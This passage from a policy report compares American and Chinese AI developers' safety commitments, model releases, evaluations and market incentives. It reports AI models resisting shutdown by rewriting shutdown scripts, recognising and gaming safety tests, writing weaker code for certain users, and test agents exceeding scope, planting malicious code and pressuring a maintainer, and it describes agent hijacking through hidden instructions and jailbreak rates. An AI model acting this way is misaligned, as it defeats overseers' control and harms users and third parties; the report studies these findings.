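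Government guidance explains the Chinese signatures better than rivalry does. CAICT belongs to China's industry ministry, which also guides the alliance that published the commitments. Singer notes that the alliance's earlier recommendations and its industry pledge of 2019 and 2020 became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese developer could therefore expect the new commitments to lead to binding rules, which was a good reason to support them early. This motive would exist even if China had no foreign rival.

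American companies may have hoped that promises would make laws seem unnecessary. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, saw developers' closer relations with official testing bodies as part of an effort to avoid strict rules in the United States and Britain. If companies signed the Seoul commitments for the same reason, it didn't work everywhere, since California later made safety frameworks compulsory.

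DeepSeek may have written its policy to prepare for European rules, which would be an example of the Brussels effect. The policy's four risk areas closely match those in the EU's code of practice, and it uses the term "systemic risk", which also appears in the EU's AI Act. But domestic criticism and advice could account for the policy without any pressure from Europe. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy also refers to red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The policy came out about a week after Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in a test.

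Foreign practice still had some influence. CAICT, an institute under a Chinese ministry, advises Chinese companies to decide how much frontier risk they will accept, and gives OpenAI's framework as an example. This is the kind of imitation that Anthropic's leaders had predicted, and it took place between rival countries, but it does not yet amount to a race to the top.

### What a signature is worth

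Signing requires almost nothing of a company, so careful and careless companies can both do it. xAI signed the Seoul text and published a framework, Mistral signed it but published no framework, and DeepSeek signed only the Chinese text. Axios reported that all three received failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 safety index. Anthropic ranked first with a C+. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their 2023 promises to the US government and found large differences between companies that had agreed to similar terms.

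Outsiders can learn more about a company from a published framework than from its signature, because they can compare the framework with what the company later does. The nine American companies published theirs before California's law took effect, so the law's penalties cannot explain why they did it. The Seoul deadline may have contributed, as may the example of the companies that had already published. These two influences are hard to separate because they occurred at the same time.

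Specific promises also give critics something to check. METR could list the companies that had missed the Paris deadline because the Seoul text required a particular document by a set date. The Chinese text sets no deadline and requires no document, so a company can meet much of it with a few examples of good practice. Public exposure did not make every company comply, though. Zhipu's missing framework was public knowledge for more than a year before it released GLM-5.3, and no Chinese law required the company to publish one.

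## What developers in rival states do when they release a model

The information a developer publishes with each model is a better measure of its care about safety than its promises are. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. According to China Economic Review, SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to 31 specific models (3.6%). Only nine models (1.1%) had a result by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

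The lower figure matters more for open-weight models, because a warning issued after launch can't reach everyone who has already downloaded the model. Thorbecke wrote that a safety report accompanied 3.6% of the releases. This is a slight overstatement, because 22 of the 31 results came after launch and a test result can contain much less than a report.

SemiAnalysis counted no American companies, so its figures can't show how far Chinese developers were behind American ones. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, and many of these must have been minor versions that posed little danger. The share may be higher for their most capable models.

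Some developers also had their models tested without the public learning how each one did. In July 2025 the state think tank CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk and nine as medium risk, according to ChinAI, a newsletter of translations by the political scientist Jeff Ding. But CAICT left the names out of most of its results. For example, it reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to provoke it. Buyers can't use anonymous results to avoid unsafe models or reward safer ones.

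### Grades for American and Chinese developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares developers in both countries. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company in each area against an absolute standard, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

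| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | United States | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− |
| Zhipu | China | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− |
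| xAI | United States | F (0.65) | D− | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is almost twice the gap between those averages, so a developer's nationality is a poor guide to its practice.

The Chinese companies did best on current harms, an area that includes standard safety benchmarks, privacy and watermarking. Zhipu and Alibaba both beat Meta there. The Chinese companies were weakest on risk assessment, the area closest to catastrophic risk, and all three failed it. Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside testing before release.

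The index measures openness as well as care. A company scores better if it answers the institute's survey, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company that did. Alibaba and DeepSeek may have had good practices that the graders never learned about. Endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence also raises a company's score, although a company could reject the statement and still test its models well. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed, and the difference of 0.01 between Zhipu and Alibaba is too small to be meaningful.

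No Chinese company's overall grade rose between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, and Zhipu's and DeepSeek's fell. The models themselves may have been improving in some ways. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the frontier models it monitors, while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

### Five releases from August to November 2026

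Five Chinese developers then took new precautions with their strongest models. Two of them, Tencent and DeepSeek, gave outsiders test results to examine.

On 28 August, Tencent released a preview of its Hy4 model on Hugging Face, where developers share open-weight models, and presented it mainly as a strong competitor. *Tencent's Hy4 AI model beats rivals in coding tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that Hy4 scored 2.99 out of 4 in Tencent's own blind test, just ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (2.94) and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 (2.92). When Tencent announced the full version on 4 November, it promised to publish the weights within days, along with system cards focused on cybersecurity and biological safety.

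The system card was 81 pages long and included outside evaluations of frontier risks. Thorbecke reports that no major Chinese AI company had done this before. The card still came more than two months after the preview, too late to inform anyone who had already downloaded that version.

Tencent also limited the cybersecurity data it used to train Hy4, according to *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026). This precaution suits an open-weight model because users can often train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, but teaching it something it never learned takes much more work.

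DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess the August version of its V4 Pro model. The *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no right to review or veto the findings. It compared the model with the April version of V4 Pro, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

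V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the strongest open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat the human baseline on some biological tests. Overall, it was much safer than the April version. In *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, Stan (2026) likewise reported both the gains and how easy it was to get round the safeguards.

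The results depended heavily on guardrails, the extra protections that a company can run around a model. V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12% with them. When testers adapted their attacks to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

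Concordia AI published results unfavourable to its client, which supports its claim to independence. But its testers could only send the model requests and read the answers. They also found that V4 Pro often recognised it was being tested, including in the shutdown tests, so it might behave differently in real use. The assessment appeared on 26 November, more than three months after the date in the model's name.

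Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Thorbecke reports. Moonshot could lose some customers as a result, since people who defend computer systems need many of the same abilities as attackers. K3.1 Pro still became the best open-weight model by Raschka's measure. Repeating the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 on the new model would show how large the reduction was.

Zhipu started further behind on safety. CAISI judged that Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.2, probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, yet Zhipu had published no cyber test results of its own. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best American models in ability but far behind in safety.

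Zhipu carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 and then released it in stages, holding back the weights at first. While a developer keeps the weights, it can watch how people use the model and block dangerous requests, and defenders get some time to fix flaws that the model can find. Those benefits mostly end once the weights are public. Anthropic's researchers and the House committees also found that GLM-5.3's safeguards were easy to get past or remove.

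Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. Keeping that version closed is in one respect the strongest of the five precautions, because Alibaba can still correct or withdraw the model. It is also the precaution with the most obvious commercial benefit.

Open-weight models still lagged behind closed ones on safety after these changes. In early December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that leading models differed widely in how safely they behaved when acting on their own, and that open-weight models did worst.

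### Why Chinese practice changed

None of the five developers is known to have said it acted to outdo an American competitor on safety, but the order of events gives some indication of what did influence them.

| 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts access to Mythos Preview | |
| June | The government orders Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 | |
| July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after a restricted preview; OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Moonshot releases Kimi K3; Xi calls for AI to stay under human control |
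| August | | Zhipu delays the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| September | AI leaders call for a slower pace | A regulator warns about loss of control and biological risks; TC260 publishes its third safety framework |
| October | | New export controls on AI; Moonshot curbs cyberattack abilities |
| November | | Tencent publishes the Hy4 system card; Concordia AI publishes its assessment of V4 Pro |

Chinese developers clearly had American examples to follow. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released powerful models to a limited group first, and Zhipu did something similar a few months later. Tencent adopted the system card, a kind of document that American developers had published for years. But Chinese developers could have copied system cards much earlier, so the American example explains their choice of practices better than it explains why they adopted them in the second half of 2026.

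The models had changed. In August Concordia AI reported that its measures of risk had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Chinese developers were approaching the level of cyber ability at which Anthropic had begun to restrict its own models. They may have reacted as Anthropic did because they feared the same danger.

The threat of foreign restrictions was growing at about the same time. On its podcast, Trivium China described American policymakers as very worried after the release of Kimi K3 and likely to restrict Chinese models further. Chinese developers had a lot to lose from such restrictions. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes what three of its four authors saw and heard around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, learned there that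 Chinese laboratories earned little at home from text models and increasingly relied on revenue from abroad. The request Graylin heard most often was for removal from American sanctions and export-control lists, and Alibaba and Tencent were both lobbying against their listings.

A company in that position has good reason to show foreigners that its models are safe. If Tencent published its system card to keep foreign customers, the case would meet the second condition for a race to the top. However, the evidence for that motive is circumstantial. American accusations against Chinese companies often concern alleged military ties, which a system card would not help disprove.

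Pressure from Chinese regulators fits the timing at least as well. Xi's speech in July and the regulator's warning, which Concordia AI covered on 10 September, came before most of the changes. The regulator warned about loss of control and the use of AI in biology. Tencent then emphasised biological safety, and DeepSeek commissioned tests for both dangers. Chinese researchers added to the pressure. In late October, a month before the commissioned assessment appeared, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported a Chinese safety group's finding that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down. AI Safety in China had earlier covered a state-affiliated think tank's finding that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

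Graylin's conversations in Shanghai also support this explanation. Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as compliance with government rules, which they already found burdensome. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers similarly criticised Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek for leaving the most extreme risks entirely to the government. Such companies are most likely to change their practice when officials ask for something different.

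No Chinese rule required these measures. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has advised on Chinese AI policy, said in an interview cited by ChinAI that China doesn't require developers of frontier models to attack their own systems regularly to find weaknesses, and instead relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. Graylin also found that regulators still cared most about political content. So the developers were probably preparing for rules they expected, such as the planned AI law.

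Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more optimistic about Chinese safety work. Triolo described a growing network of laboratories, standards bodies and evaluators, and thought Xi's remarks showed that the country's safety researchers now deserved to be taken seriously. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, had the technical skill to test frontier models. But it also built its own models, and there was little public sign that it could demand access to a competitor's model before release. Tencent, DeepSeek and other developers could choose whether to invite outside testers.

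Commercial motives best explain Alibaba's more closed approach. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that this was a business decision, not a technical or political one. A company can charge for access to a closed model, whereas anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer. Keeping a model closed may still make it safer, but Alibaba would have had the same commercial reason to close a harmless one.

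The government may have influenced that decision too. According to OODA Loop, the commerce ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July about limiting foreign downloads of model weights while letting foreign customers use the models as a service. Alibaba later did something similar with its strongest model. Yet laboratory leaders told Graylin they had felt no pressure to close their models. Concordia AI also stressed, in its October coverage of China's new export controls, that the controls did not mean the end of open-weight releases. Such controls would in any case mainly keep Chinese technology out of competitors' hands.

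The commercial explanation doesn't fit the other four developers nearly as well. Tencent and Zhipu published their weights, Moonshot made its model less capable in one area, and DeepSeek, which Graylin describes as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model, paid for a critical report. These companies most likely acted because models had become more dangerous and because Chinese officials and researchers put pressure on them, using methods drawn from American practice. Fear of losing foreign markets may also have contributed, and it is the only one of the four explanations that would clearly make this a race between states.

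### Whether chip limits reduce safety testing

Several people Graylin met in Shanghai argued that American restrictions on chip exports make Chinese AI less safe. Testing a frontier model takes computing power, they said, and a lab short of it will test less thoroughly. In their view, the United States would supply more chips if it really cared about safety.

The shortage is real. Writers for Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, visited Chinese AI companies, and practically every researcher they met complained about it. The writers drew the opposite conclusion about policy, arguing that tighter controls were the most effective way for the United States to stay ahead.

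The claim that the chip shortage reduces testing is harder to assess. It comes from people who want the chips, and Graylin gives no figures for how much computing power the laboratories use for safety tests or how many tests they have cancelled. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Graylin's other finding, because a company that treats safety as compliance will do the tests that officials expect and may well use any extra chips to train a larger model.

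The events of the autumn also count against a strong version of the argument. Tencent and DeepSeek produced more safety evidence than before while advanced chips were still scarce, so the shortage had not been the only obstacle. A weaker version is plausible. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources can make a developer both faster and safer when it has few competitors, and some of the most demanding tests, such as long simulated cyberattacks, may use too much computing power for a laboratory that has to ration it.

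### Whether American developers have responded

A race to the top requires both sides to improve their safety practices, and so far there is no sign that the Chinese measures have changed American practice. The most similar American precautions were a response to pressure from the US government and came before Zhipu had delayed any weights. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the government had asked for time to assess its abilities. The government had already intervened over Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber abilities.

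Before then, competition had weakened American promises. The Future of Life Institute notes that when the leading American developers weakened their pledges to pause, some made their restraint depend on what competitors did. Anthropic and OpenAI also said they would support a slowdown, but neither offered to go first, and both would support it only if developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

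Chinese state media also saw rivalry behind the American call for a slower pace in September. Morales (2026) reports in *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* that *China Daily* suggested Amodei wanted to blunt China's progress. Even if that were true, Amodei would have been responding to the growing abilities of Chinese models, not to their safety.

The closest thing to an American response is the test of GLM-5.3 by Anthropic's researchers, who compared it with their own company's models to draw attention to a lead in safety. That is competition over safety, but a company can publish such a comparison without improving anything.

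American developers may have had nothing to match. The leading American companies already published system cards and used outside testers, so Tencent and DeepSeek were catching up with them. Chinese developers could more easily set an example in open-weight models, where they lead. If Tencent's limits on training data or Moonshot's reduction in cyber abilities prove hard for users to undo, American companies that publish weights, as Amazon does with its Ergo model, would have a method to copy and a competitor to keep up with. However, most of the Chinese changes are only weeks old, and a developer usually needs longer than that to plan, train and test a new model.

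## Whether foreign buyers reward safer AI

Chinese AI labs increasingly rely on revenue from abroad, so foreign customers could in principle make them more careful. If one state's models gained a reputation for safety, foreign buyers could come to prefer them, and developers in the rival state could raise their own standards to win back the lost business. European crash tests helped set off a similar process among Chinese carmakers.

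AI buyers have no equivalent of a car's star rating, and their choice may cost a careless developer very little.

### Hidden quality and costly signals

The economist George Akerlof explained the first difficulty in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using second-hand cars. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers don't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the average quality of the cars still on sale falls.

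The same can happen with AI. Suppose one model in four is carefully made. Such a model is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $75 to supply, while a carelessly made one is worth $60 and costs $50. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $70. Careful developers lose at least $5 on every sale, although buyers would have paid up to $100 for a model they knew was carefully made. In practice, a developer in this position is more likely to drop its precautions than to leave the market.

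Michael Spence, another economist, described a way out in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't observe ability directly, but a degree can indicate it if the degree is easier for able students to get than for others. More generally, a signal has to be harder to fake than to earn. In the AI example, a careless developer that passes for careful can charge $40 more, so it will fake any signal that costs less than $40 to fake. A careful developer can spend up to $25 on a signal. The signal therefore has to cost less than $25 to earn and more than $40 to fake.

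A signature on a voluntary commitment fails this condition, since any developer can sign with almost no effort. A system card takes more work, but the developer chooses which results to put in it. An outside test is harder to fake, provided the model behaves the same way in the test as in use, which is becoming less certain. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American models. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its developer gets a good result without having made the model safe in use, even if nobody at the company meant to cheat.

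Some defects are very hard for a single customer to detect. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) describes a test in which Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced code that was 19% more likely to be hackable when the request came from an American defence contractor. The contractor would see only its own code and have nothing to compare it with.

Even a perfectly informed buyer might refuse to pay for the extra $25 of precautions if they protected only strangers.

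### American and British tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's testing body, has done the most to show foreigners how safe Chinese models are. In its first evaluation, in September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were private, so developers could not have prepared for those.

The most important finding for businesses was about agent hijacking. For example, if an AI agent sorts a company's email, an attacker might send it a message containing hidden instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

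CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get around a model's safeguards. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Unlike hijacking, which harms the customer who runs the agent, jailbreaking mostly harms other people, because the customer is the one misusing the model.

Later evaluations covered less.

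| Model | Published | Tested for | Main safety finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Ability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaking, political content | Much easier to hijack and jailbreak than American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Ability, political content | Heavy censorship in Chinese, little in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Ability, cost | None |
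| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Ability, hijacking, misuse | Resisted hijacking fairly well but helped to develop cyberattacks |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cyberattacks | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting them |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of a hijacking test. The testers hid attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents in a simulated office. They tried 31 publicly known attacks, picked the most effective one for each model, and used it on fresh cases. None of these attempts succeeded against GLM-5.2. The testers also used an automated system that kept generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

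GLM-5.2 did less well on misuse. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but none of ten practical tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

GLM-5.2 was therefore best at the kind of safety that protects its user. One would expect this if buyers rewarded safety, but Zhipu published no hijacking results of its own, and it probably would have if it were using this strength to attract customers. The result also doesn't show that Chinese models have improved since 2025, because CAISI tested a different developer's model with different attacks.

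UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on the simulated network attack and on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best American models did so on 20 of the flaws on average. K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models had succeeded in six and seven out of ten. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so it was easier to attack than a well-run company's network.

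The institutes published these results on 23 July, a week after K3's launch and four days before Moonshot released the weights, so foreign companies could read them before downloading the model. But the results were little help in choosing between models. K3 was less dangerous than the best American models because it was less capable, and a buyer might count its lower capability against it. A hijacking test would have been more informative about a company's own risk, but the evaluation did not include one.

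### Whether buyers can trust a rival's test

CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to beat foreign ones. When CAISI published its 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A buyer in Brazil or Indonesia therefore has reason to suspect that CAISI will look harder for faults in Chinese models than in American ones.

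But some of CAISI's findings have favoured Chinese developers. In 2025 it found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but by May 2026 it had found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. CAISI describes its methods in detail, and anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and repeat the public tests.

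The set-up can still affect the comparison. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without additional protection, while the American models in the safety tests had their developers' filters switched on. The comparison is fair for a company that downloads the weights and adds no filters, but it may make GLM-5.2 look less safe than it is for customers of Zhipu's online service, which CAISI did not test.

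Buyers can be more confident when testers with different interests agree, as they did about the cyber abilities of Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks, and Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic also rated its abilities highly. Japan's AI Safety Institute then tested the model itself and found it more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Japan is an American ally, but it has no frontier developer whose sales depend on the result.

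Britain's institute has shown its independence by publishing bad results for American models. *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为* (张, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes a British cybersecurity test of seven models. In ten of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions that clearly went beyond the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer.

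The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, and nobody was harmed. Both companies replied that the set-up did not represent normal use. Xinhua included these points, and its report shows that Chinese media can also use a Western tester's results to warn readers about the rival's products.

Chinese testing bodies offer foreign buyers less information, since most of CAICT's published results are anonymous. Concordia AI's critical assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro was more useful, and it may still have value as a signal even though DeepSeek paid for it. Agreeing in advance to publication without a veto is riskier for a careless developer than for a careful one, so it meets Spence's condition for a credible signal. However, developers who expect bad results can decline to be tested.

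The speed of these assessments also matters, because a company may build a new model into its products within days. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the model came out. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, proposed that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release.

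### Bans on DeepSeek

Governments began to restrict DeepSeek within weeks of its rise to fame in January 2025, long before CAISI published any test results.

| Government | Measure in 2025 | Main stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Blocked the app in January | Poor answers about its use of personal data |
| Taiwan | Barred public agencies from using it, January to February | Leaks of information to China |
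| Australia | Removed it from government devices in February | National security |
| South Korea | Suspended new downloads in February | Breaches of privacy law |
| Czech Republic | Barred it from public administration in July | Chinese state access to data |

All five governments were worried about data or dependence on a Chinese company. None said its main concern was that DeepSeek might help someone build a weapon or that its developers might lose control of it. The measures mainly targeted DeepSeek's app and online service. A company that ran the downloaded weights on its own computers avoided most of the data problem, though the model was just as easy to hijack.

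South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek's app is the clearest case of a foreign market making a Chinese developer raise a standard. The regulator named specific faults and made clear that correcting them would restore access. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy and let users opt out of having their conversations used for training. The app returned to South Korean app stores after about ten weeks.

A ban based on nationality gives developers no incentive to improve safety. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House committees that investigated Chinese AI in 2026 want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. If Congress adopted this proposal, a Chinese developer could not win the business back by making its models safer. The committees also recommended systematic evaluation of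 Chinese models, which could reward improvement if the results affected who was allowed to sell.

American procurement rules rank these concerns similarly. A White House memorandum of April 2025 directs federal agencies to prefer American AI, avoid depending on a single supplier, and stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. These terms mainly protect the government's independence and data.

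### Adoption, price and safety results

Private buyers have taken up Chinese models quickly. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that downloads of Chinese open-weight models first overtook those of American ones in 2025. Developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's national AI programme based a recent model on it. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) puts cumulative downloads of Qwen models at nearly one billion.

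| Models | Adoption | Price | Safety result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen | Nearly 1 billion downloads by August 2026 | Most versions free to download | D− overall and F for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index |
| DeepSeek | Downloads up nearly 1,000% from January to September 2025 | V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks | R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests after a jailbreak |
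| Moonshot's Kimi | K2 Thinking had a tenth of DeepSeek R1's downloads after one month | K3 much cheaper to run than the leading American models | K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks |

Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one person may download a model many times and never run it, while a single download can serve millions of customers. Even so, the totals make it unlikely that foreign users heavily penalized poor safety. They might have adopted Chinese models faster if the test results had been better, but price seems to have mattered far more. *Red Lines* found that Chinese models cost up to 17 times less than comparable American ones on platforms that sell access to both.

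A low price does not guarantee success. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads a month after its release as OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, had a month after its own. Foreign users may have trusted the American company more, but K2 Thinking was also far too large for most people to run on their own machines, while gpt-oss came in sizes that many could run.

### Why companies choose Chinese models

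The House committees obtained documents from three American companies that use Chinese models and concluded that businesses adopt these models because of cost, the freedom to customise them, and performance close to that of the best models. The committees had already accepted most of these reasons as legitimate in a letter to one of the companies, the food delivery platform DoorDash, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

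IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. It also reports that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. DoorDash could replace most of them almost immediately, but one would take six months.

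Both companies took a security precaution by running the models themselves, which the committees agreed greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. But hosting a model in America doesn't make it harder to hijack, and it doesn't protect people from attackers elsewhere who use the same model.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything. This weakens the third step of the export channel, in which careless developers lose business. If Airbnb switched to a safer model, Alibaba would lose a well-known user and some influence but no direct revenue. Such losses may grow, since the House Homeland Security Committee reports that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

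The final customer often doesn't know which model a product uses. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot. The public found out only after an independent developer identified it. Until then, programmers who cared about Moonshot's safety record could not have acted on it. The House committees proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would at least let customers consider a model's safety record when choosing a product.

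American buyers have also defended their access to open-weight models. *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (Uren, 2026) reports that 76 companies signed an open letter supporting these models after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that Chinese developers might face trade restrictions. Chatham House similarly argued that a ban in Britain would most hurt small firms that can't afford the fees of the largest American developers.

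Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore safety and security for a lower upfront cost. Airbnb's choice of American servers suggests that he overstates this. Companies do take precautions against risks to themselves when they are cheap and easy to understand.

### What the market has paid for

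One good reason to think that trust drives adoption is the way Chinese developers sell their models. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said the company had to publish its weights to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". An API lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's own computers. On this account, Zhipu gave away its main product to overcome distrust. Li also gave a simpler commercial motive, which was that open models make a company famous and some of the new users later pay for other services.

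DeepSeek changed its privacy practices to get back into South Korea, and many foreign companies still pay much higher prices for American models. Part of the premium is for the models' superior ability, but some customers are probably also paying for a supplier they trust. If so, foreign buyers already reward developers for being trustworthy, and better tests could lead them to reward other kinds of safety too.

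The weak point in this case is that buyers' trust depends on where their data goes and whether a foreign company can cut them off. Publishing a model's weights addresses both concerns, because a customer can keep the model on its own servers and go on using it whatever the developer or its government decides. But the developer can then no longer enforce its safeguards, so the most effective way to win a foreign customer's trust can increase catastrophic risk.

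Buyers have clearly paid for reliability, since they choose models that do the job well for the price. They have rewarded security when it meant control over where their data is kept, but there is little sign that they compare how well models resist hijacking. Control of political content has influenced their choices less. Kimi K2 Thinking repeated about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI questioned it in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Moonshot may have relaxed the limits for foreign users, or the model may have learned from different material in each language.

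No buyer in this evidence chose a model because it was less likely to contribute to a catastrophe. Every company is a possible victim of cyberattacks and so has a selfish reason to want dangerous models off the market, but even a well-informed and cautious buyer has little reason to refuse one. A bank that refuses to use GLM-5.3 gives up a cheap model and is no safer from attackers who have already downloaded it.

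## Standing, alliances and access as rewards for safety

Governments can act together in a way that individual buyers can't. They, rather than companies, decide which states sit in international bodies, which count as partners, and which may buy advanced chips or use the strongest models. If they granted these things only to states with careful developers, a government could gain by raising its standards even if no customer cared about safety.

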